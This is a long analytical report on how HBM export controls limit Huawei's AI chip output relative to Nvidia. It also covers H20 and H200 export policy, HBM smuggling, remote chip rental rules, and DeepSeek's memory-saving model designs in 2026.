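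Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM in the usual sense. The 950PR holds as much memory as the 910C but has half the bandwidth. A purported photograph shows memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The chip also entered mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. Epoch AI concludes that the memory is probably close to LPDDR, though CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei.

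This division works well for the model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters from the first section. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, either chip needs about 0.28 seconds of arithmetic. Reading the parameters takes 0.044 seconds on the 950PR and 0.018 seconds on the 950DT, so the 950PR's slower memory barely matters. In decode for a single user, the 950PR can generate at most 23 tokens a second and the 950DT at most 57.

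A data centre that divides the work this way still needs enough decode chips to answer the prompts its prefill chips read. Demand for decode chips is high. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

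Prices also show how much buyers value the faster memory. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT, while a 950PR sold for a little over 80,000 yuan. The quoted price was about three times as high, although the two chips have the same processor. Some of the difference may reflect other components or a higher profit margin, but most of it probably comes from the memory.

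All these prices were rising. According to Reuters, Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 20% to 50% in two months, depending on the contract. The Straits Times put the increase at 60% and reported that Huawei blamed tight component supplies. Since the start of the year, the 950PR had gone up from about 60,000 yuan and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

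Reuters' sources blamed the rise in Huawei's chip prices on the cost of HBM, for which Chinese companies paid several times the foreign price on the grey market. Strong demand for AI chips would also push prices up, so the increases alone do not prove that memory is the cause. The price of the 950PR rose by about a third, even though its memory is slower and probably not standard HBM.

The price increases also weaken one of Huawei's selling points. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which has twice the bandwidth, so the two chips offered the same bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. Many Chinese buyers will pay that price anyway because they cannot legally buy a B300.

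### How much output the shortage cost

If Patel and colleagues were right that Huawei had enough logic dies for 5 million chips, the memory shortage cut its 2026 output by about 70%. It cut total computing power by more, nearly 80%, because 5 million 910Cs would have matched about 4 million H100s.

The export control probably caused only part of that loss. Five million 910Cs would need 640 million GB of HBM. Epoch AI's figures imply a world supply of roughly 3.2 billion GB in 2026, so Huawei would have had to buy about a fifth of it in a year when every AI chip designer was short of memory. It could have done so only by outbidding Nvidia and others, or by ordering early enough for the memory makers to expand production.

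Huawei's loss from the control therefore falls within a range that depends on how much HBM it could otherwise have bought on the open market. If it could have bought only a little more, the main loss was the lower bandwidth of 750,000 chips. If it could have bought all it wanted, it lost about 3.5 million chips. Even the smaller loss matters for decode and reinforcement learning, since a 950PR has 40% of the bandwidth of a 950DT.

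Other shortages could have appeared before Huawei reached 5 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, after which Huawei would depend on SMIC's yields and on Chinese packaging companies. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

### The gap with Nvidia

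Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of that, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast.

This comparison includes all of Huawei's memory sources. To find out what Huawei could sustain after the stockpile is gone, Epoch AI also modelled its output with Chinese HBM alone. The gap in computing power is then

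*G* = *M* × *C*

where *M* is Nvidia's supply of usable HBM divided by Huawei's, and *C* is the computing power that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of HBM divided by what Huawei gets. Usable HBM depends on how many wafers the memory makers devote to it and how much survives manufacturing and packaging.

| Nvidia's advantage with Huawei on Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
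| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Counting only chips made with Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 gap with Nvidia is about eight times as wide as it is when every memory source is included. Chips that use foreign HBM or LPDDR therefore provide most of Huawei's computing power this year. By 2028, Chinese HBM alone could support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, which is a little more than Huawei makes now with memory from all sources but only 1% of Nvidia's output.

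#### What the model assumes

The results depend heavily on how quickly Chinese memory makers expand. Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT from SemiAnalysis, which expects the company to devote 30,000 wafer starts a month to HBM in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes that:

- CXMT reaches each of these levels only at the end of the year, and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip.
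- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers take more.
- XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.
- Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.
- Huawei has enough logic dies and packaging capacity to use all the HBM it gets.

The timing assumptions cut Huawei's estimated output for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT expanded early in the year, or its wafers moved through the factories faster, Huawei could have considerably more chips than the model predicts. Even four times the estimated output would be only about one-fiftieth of Nvidia's. The model also assumes that Huawei has enough logic dies and packaging, and a shortage of either would reduce its output further.

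#### Bandwidth instead of calculation speed

Huawei's output is larger relative to Nvidia's when Epoch AI measures both by memory bandwidth. By that measure, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM equal 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4% and 3.2% of Nvidia's output.

This measure suits decode better, so Huawei may be somewhat more competitive at serving models than at pre-training them. The gap is still large, and both measures leave out software. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips probably deliver a smaller share of their theoretical performance.

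#### Heavy smuggling and faster growth

Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible, estimating that it would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB. Recent prices make it look even less likely. A Shenzhen broker quoted in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) priced one HBM3E unit at about $4,000. If a unit holds 24 to 36 GB, that is $111 to $167 per GB, and the same amount of memory would cost around $300 billion or more.

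For 2030, Epoch AI assumed that Chinese companies would start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, though some analysts expect 1.4 million wafers a month. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, China's HBM capacity would be 18 times as large as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because Huawei has not published specifications for the chip it would sell in 2030.

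### Why chip performance matters more by 2028

Memory accounts for about 80% of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 and about half in 2028, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia and enough logic dies to go with it, the 2026 gap would shrink from about 200 times to 2.7 times. In 2028, the same change would still leave Nvidia 9 times ahead.

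Epoch AI describes this as a shift of the bottleneck from memory to chip performance. Memory would still limit how many chips Huawei could make in 2028, since in the model's smuggling test extra HBM raises Huawei's output almost in proportion. But each chip would add less computing power relative to Nvidia's.

Export controls on lithography machines explain much of the performance difference between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's process to stay about twice as dense through 2030. Huawei plans to double chip performance with each of its next two generations, the 960 and the 970, but SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies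 or more dies in each package, both of which make manufacturing harder.

Huawei also helps make up for its weak individual chips by connecting more of them into one system. Its new SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, although traffic between distant parts of the system can slow it down. Connecting more chips does not reduce the need for memory, since each added chip needs its own.

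The figure of 9 for 2028 also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its chips. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Early reports gave it 1 TB, but Nvidia has since explored smaller amounts because HBM is scarce and expensive. With 1 TB and the same processor, the Rubin Ultra would have a quarter as much computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia's advantage on this measure therefore comes partly from its response to the memory shortage.

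Huawei could also put less HBM beside each processor. It would then need more logic dies for the same amount of memory, and SMIC's capacity to make them might become the limit. The controls on memory and lithography reinforce each other because a country can compensate for a shortage of HBM with more or better logic only if it can make enough of that logic.

### Huawei's own-brand HBM

Huawei presents the 950DT's memory, HiZQ 2.0, as its own design but has not disclosed who makes it. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

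CXMT is the most likely Chinese source of HBM for Huawei. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, and The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* later reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. The design of the 950DT also fits what CXMT can probably make. The 96 GB and 144 GB versions have the same bandwidth, which suggests that both have four stacks and that the 96 GB version uses stacks of 8 dies instead of 12. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing the 8-die stacks.

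Some of the memory may still be foreign. Stan cites a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next chip, the 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of these customers to find the HBM themselves. The report relies on unnamed sources. Both Korean companies said they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. If the report is right, a Huawei label on the memory is weak evidence of where the DRAM dies came from, and Epoch AI may have credited Chinese makers with too many of the 950DTs.

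Huawei is also working on a more advanced HBM design. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reports that the draft programme of a major chip conference in February 2027 includes a Huawei paper on HBM. According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), the design has twice the data-connection density of the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. That could allow higher bandwidth, but there is no evidence yet that the design is close to production. Huawei would still need a partner that can make the DRAM dies and stack them at a good yield.

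Huawei will soon need much more of this memory. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the launch date for the 960DT, which Peddie says is three quarters earlier than planned. A 960PR will follow in the third quarter, so Huawei seems to be keeping separate chips for prefill and decode. The 960DT will have 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It will have three times the memory of the smaller 950DT and about twice the computing power. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to go into 240,000 950DTs in 2026, but the same amount would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs.

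## Foreign memory that still reaches China inside finished chips

Because the December 2024 rule exempts HBM already packaged with a processor, only the AI chip rules determine whether that memory can go to China. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that those rules were based on a chip's calculation speed and silicon area, and did not cover the size or bandwidth of its memory. A chip with a slow processor and plenty of HBM could therefore go to China legally. So could a fast chip, if the US government licensed it.

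### The H20 and the case for a bandwidth limit

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under American limits. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for computing power and exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same processors as the restricted chips but slower links. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and added a limit on computing power per square millimetre. Nvidia then made the H20, which has a far slower processor than the H100 but more memory.

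The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the controls begin for a chip with such a large die. The table compares the H20 with other chips, using the example from the first section: a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a single user.

| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | HBM (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Seconds to read the prompt | Most tokens written per second |
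|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 57 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.28 | 48 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.28 | 69 |
| Huawei 910C | about 780 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.36 | 46 |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to process the prompt, but it generates the answer about a fifth faster. It also has 26 GB left for users' caches after loading the model, compared with 10 GB on the H100, so it can serve more people at once.

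This is why some analysts wanted the controls to include a threshold for memory bandwidth. A limit on calculation speed does little to restrict decode, which reinforcement learning depends on. Patel and colleagues could easily imagine a Chinese developer pre-training a model on H800s, doing the later training on H20s and serving the result on a mix of H20s and Huawei chips. The H20 also directly undercut the control on memory, because every 100,000 H20s carry 9.6 million GB of HBM, as much as 75,000 Huawei 910Cs.

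In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD disclosed that the same requirement applied to its MI308. The government imposed this bandwidth test through notices to individual companies instead of a published rule. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

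The government reversed course in July and said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. According to Patel and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales had to resume so that China would restart its exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets. Beijing then pressed Chinese technology companies not to buy the H20. Patel and colleagues thought the companies still wanted it and expected Nvidia to sell several hundred thousand chips, but Nvidia reported in November 2025 that it had not received large orders.

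### The decision to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the H100's processor and much more memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the computing power of the best one China could legally buy before the decision, and 3.54 times afterwards. The change in memory was smaller, since the H200 has only 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20.

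The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB a second of memory bandwidth. The published rules now included a bandwidth threshold, but it served to limit which chips qualified for the looser review. It was also more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth.

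To qualify for this review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exporting it will not delay any American customer's order.
- Production for China does not take up foundry capacity that American users need for similar or better chips.
- Total shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
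- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment in the United States before export.
- The buyer screens its own customers, keeps unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and has no prohibited military use for them.

In describing these conditions, the Bureau mentions foundry capacity but not HBM, which was scarcer. The policy also applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. By default, the Bureau still refuses Chinese companies that want the chips for sites in other countries. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States, where the government collected its 25% as a tariff, before sending them to China.

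### How many H200s arrived

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was less willing to allow the purchases. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to run their finished models on Chinese processors. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

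Deliveries were slow. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each in August. By early November, AsiaOne's sources said, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and small numbers had come in by indirect routes. If all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would be about 100,000, so the mainland total was probably in the tens of thousands.

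The same sources said another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. That number seems inconsistent with Nvidia's accounts. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each. In late 2025 an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or roughly $37,000 per chip. At $20,000 to $37,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would cover only 65,000 to 120,000 chips. Some of the stock may have come from other sellers or been sold in another quarter, but Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before mid-July unlikely. The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and may be much too high.

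On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It did not explain why.

Even small deliveries contain a lot of memory. At 141 GB each, 100,000 H200s hold 14.1 million GB of HBM, enough for about 110,000 Huawei 910Cs or 147,000 of the smaller version of the 950DT. That is about a sixth of the HBM in all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026, and about 60% of the share expected to come from Chinese suppliers. Those H200s also have as much total memory bandwidth as 150,000 910Cs. If the 600,000 chips exist and Beijing lets them in, they will bring in 85 million GB of HBM, almost exactly as much as Huawei's entire expected 2026 output contains.

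Huawei could not put the memory in an H200 into its own chips, because the stacks are bonded into the H200's package. But for serving a model or running reinforcement learning, a Chinese developer can use the H200 itself in place of a Huawei chip that could not be made because of the memory shortage, and the H200 has better software.

Chinese buyers still paid high prices for the chips they could get. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier, and a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker graphics card that Nvidia can export, for more than $35 billion. Nvidia's RTX Pro cards generally use GDDR instead of HBM, so they suit prefill better than decode.

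### HBM attached to simple chips

In late 2024 and early 2025, according to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used the exemption for packaged memory to ship Samsung HBM to China, loosely attached to very simple processors so that buyers could remove it. The processors were also too weak for the AI chip limits to apply.

Patel and colleagues detected the trade mainly through company accounts. Taiwan's listed companies publish revenue monthly, so analysts can quickly spot a sudden jump and check whether the company's known business explains it. They disclosed their findings privately in late January 2025 and published them later. Patel and colleagues took the companies' return to normal revenue as a sign that the trade had stopped.

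The method works best on a small listed company whose sales suddenly jump. It cannot show what the company shipped, and a fall in revenue might mean that the trade has moved to a private company that doesn't publish its accounts. Patel and colleagues warned that other smuggling could be going on. Epoch AI's estimate that newly smuggled memory will go into 80,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips relies on the same kind of evidence.

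Prices suggest that the trade continued. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times as much. So some foreign memory still gets through, but far too little to meet demand. If smugglers could bring in all the HBM that Chinese companies wanted, competition among the smugglers would push the price down towards the price abroad. The worldwide shortage cannot explain the whole premium, because buyers outside China face it too.

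### Chips rented in other countries

A Chinese company can also use foreign memory without importing it, by renting chips abroad. Until November 2026, American controls generally applied to moving a chip but not to using one over the internet. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ByteDance was renting Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google, and had trained its Seed models on a cloud service in the United States. Malaysia also became a large market for Nvidia.

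They preferred renting to selling, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer and an inspector can visit Malaysia more easily than China. For Chinese customers, chips rented abroad are more useful for training a model than for serving it to people in China, because Beijing does not allow large volumes of Chinese data to leave the country.

Some chips sent to such data centres may have ended up in China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes an American criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

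On 19 November 2026 a new rule extended the controls to rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-owned companies computing power above a set limit. The limit is a combined score of 12 million under the chip rules' scoring system, equal to about 760 H200s or a little over 200 of Nvidia's B300s. A leading developer needs far more than that to train a large model. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work over several sites.

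Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for qualifying American-owned buyers. It is too early to know how many licences the Bureau will grant. Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments the same week the rule appeared, so Chinese developers faced losing two legal sources of foreign memory at about the same time.

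### The argument over selling finished chips

Supporters of selling H200s to China say it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Kessler said sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

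AI Frontiers explains how H200 sales to China could fit with strict controls on memory. If Chinese companies can buy H200s, they will have less reason to buy worse chips from Huawei. Meanwhile, the ban on HBM sold separately stops Huawei from making enough good chips to catch up. Huawei would then lose customers and the experience of serving them.

Patel and colleagues rejected this reasoning before the H200 decision, when Nvidia hoped to sell China a version of its Blackwell chip. They noted that China had set out to make its own chips before the United States restricted any, and argued that foreign chips would help it through the shortage until its own factories could take over. They wanted Washington to offer a better chip only when China could make something comparable to the larger-memory version of the H20 in significant volumes. The H200 decision came well before that, as Huawei's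 950DT, the first of its chips to match the H20's bandwidth, was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

H200s take business from Huawei only if Huawei has chips left to sell. In 2026 it had none to spare, so imported H200s mostly added to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei chips. Large imports might still have hurt Huawei by holding down its prices and leaving it less money to invest. That effect would grow once Chinese memory makers could supply enough HBM and Huawei had to compete for buyers.

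Beijing's response further weakens the case for sales, because the United States cannot make China buy enough chips to hurt Huawei. In January, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. China later admitted small numbers for training but reserved everyday use for Chinese processors. This gave developers some of the foreign chips they most needed and protected Huawei's market.

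## Chinese AI developers with less memory: how far behind they fall

DeepSeek, which releases its models for anyone to download, is the best-documented Chinese developer working with scarce memory. It publishes how much memory its models use, which most American developers keep secret, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has spoken openly about the lack of computing power. In 2026 the company judged its best model to be 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning, and Liang put China's AI industry as a whole 6 to 18 months behind the American one, both smaller gaps than one would expect from the chip shortage.

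### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The failure is weak evidence of the memory control's effect, because Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, and Chinese companies still held millions of stacks of foreign HBM at the time. Immature software is a bigger problem for training than for serving a finished model, because training requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks and one fault can halt them all, while a chip that fails during serving affects only a few users.

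Chinese chips still do better at running models than at training them, according to Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026). The refining in the title is a shorter stage that follows the main training. Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei's first training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek and Huawei are also designing future chips together, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

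On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 and said the system already handled substantial traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek has not said what share of its users Huawei's chips serve. Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer and then received about 138 tokens a second. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) identifies the chip as the 950DT, the version with HBM.

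The wait is short because DeepSeek had already processed most of each prompt in an earlier request and cached the result. Without the cache, one 950DT would need about 1.6 seconds of 8-bit arithmetic to process 98,000 tokens with this model. DeepSeek also chose which two hours of data to publish, so performance may be worse on an ordinary day.

DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Even so, Shan and Patel write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect it to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

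Liang told investors that DeepSeek had only enough computing power for models of roughly 10 billion parameters, and that larger ones would need far more than it could get, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). He probably meant the parameters a model uses for each token, since DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion in total. He estimated the lag at 6 to 18 months, according to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026). Liang attributed the gap mainly to computing power rather than talent, but as a founder he has an incentive to persuade investors of this.

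### How DeepSeek saves memory

DeepSeek has reduced both kinds of data that a chip reads for each token: the model's parameters and the key-value cache.

#### Compressing the cache

In standard attention, every layer of a model stores a set of keys and values for every token. With multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a layer stores one short list of numbers, *c*, and recovers the keys *k* and values *v* from it when needed:

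*k* = *Pc* and *v* = *Qc*

where *P* and *Q* are tables of numbers that the model learns in training and that serve for every token. The chip does a little more arithmetic and reads much less data, a good exchange when memory is the limit. DeepSeek's V3 model stores 576 numbers per layer this way. The example model in the first section stores 2,048.

V4, from 2026, shrinks the cache further by merging the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, which serves as both key and value. In some layers, the model also reads only the entries that a quick search ranks as most relevant to each new token. A small window of recent tokens stays unmerged, because the latest words usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper on the model.

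V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, also shares the cache between layers. Only four of its 40 layers create a cache of the whole conversation, and 34 others reuse it. The remaining two use only recent tokens. Storing the shared cache in 4-bit numbers reduces it to 890 bytes per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache for 100,000 tokens (GB) |
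|---|---|---|
| Example model from the first section | 328,000 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389,000 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,000 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,600 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.09 |

The V3 figure follows from the model's 61 layers at 16 bits per number, and the V1 and V4-Flash figures follow from the ratios DeepSeek gives. A chip with 40 GB free could hold one conversation of this length with V1 and about 450 with V4.1-Flash.

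Such heavy compression may have drawbacks that DeepSeek has not found yet. Its tests showed no systematic loss of ability, but the company warns that the search could pick the wrong entries in cases it did not test.

#### Activating part of the model

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Each layer of V4.1-Flash sends a token to six of 384 experts, plus one that every token passes through. The model uses only 16 billion of the 552 billion parameters in its main network to generate a token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. This is how a 950DT can deliver 138 tokens a second to one user, while the 70-billion-parameter example model could reach at most 57.

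The method reduces the bandwidth and arithmetic needed but not the memory capacity, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Even at 4 bits each, 552 billion parameters take up 276 GB, nearly all the memory of two of the larger 950DTs. The method also makes batching harder. Each expert processes on average one token in 64, so an operator needs a batch 64 times as large to use each expert as often as the parameters of an ordinary model.

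DeepSeek and others therefore spread the experts over many chips and pool requests from many users. Epoch AI thinks this suits Huawei's very large linked systems, because the messages between chips are mostly tiny and the speed of each link matters less.

#### Using smaller numbers

Parameters stored in 4 bits take up a quarter as much space as 16-bit ones. The example model would shrink to 35 GB, and a 950DT could generate up to 114 tokens a second with it instead of 57. V4 stores its experts in 4 bits and most of its cache in 8. Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it, so DeepSeek simulated the rounding during the later stages of training to let the model adapt.

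On current chips, the gain is in memory, not calculation speed. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing hardware multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers.

#### Separating prefill from decode

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so each group can have the hardware that suits it. It also designed V4.1-Flash around this separation. Except for its last 128 tokens, the prompt passes through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, and the cache for the other 20 comes from the output of the first 20. Prefill therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token, half as many as decode.

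After prefill, the system has to send the cache to the decode chips. For a prompt of 98,000 tokens, the cache is about 88 MB with V4.1-Flash, compared with 32 GB for the example model. The small size also makes it practical to keep the caches of old conversations on ordinary solid-state drives. DeepSeek keeps them there for at least 72 hours, so they take up no HBM while the user is away, and the user's next prompt needs little new calculation.

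#### Why the savings do not close the gap

Competitors can copy all of these methods because DeepSeek publishes its designs, and its newly released code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI points out that methods that reduce the need for memory bandwidth would ease Nvidia's limits as well as Huawei's. If two developers both serve four times as many users per chip, the one with a tenth as many chips as the other still serves a tenth as many users.

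Saving memory helps a developer short of memory more than one short of processors or electricity. American developers may also have had similar methods for some time without publishing them. The savings have still lowered the memory a competitive model needs, which matters to a developer who could not otherwise have served one.

### The delay that a shortage implies

With *k* as the size of the shortage, so that *k* = 10 means a tenth of the computing power, the formula from the first section gives a delay in years of

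*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*

where *g* is the yearly growth in the computing power that frontier developers use for training. If *g* is 4, a tenfold shortage means a delay of about 1.7 years. After that time, the developer with less has as much as the leader had at the start.

Huawei's output in 2026 is expected to be less than 4% of Nvidia's, which would put *k* at about 25. The formula leaves out better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. If these multiply effective compute by *a* each year and both sides can use them, the delay falls to ln *k* / ln(*ga*).

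| Shortage (*k*) | Delay with fourfold growth | Delay if algorithms add another factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 11 months |
| 25 | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |

The last row is roughly where Huawei would stand in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM. The factor of 3 is an assumption. A developer short of chips may not get the full benefit, because it needs chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

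### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the actual lag are much lower than 2.3 years. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro three to six months behind on reasoning tests. At fourfold annual growth, a lag of seven months corresponds to a shortage of just over twofold, and Liang's 6 to 18 months corresponds to a shortage of two- to eightfold.

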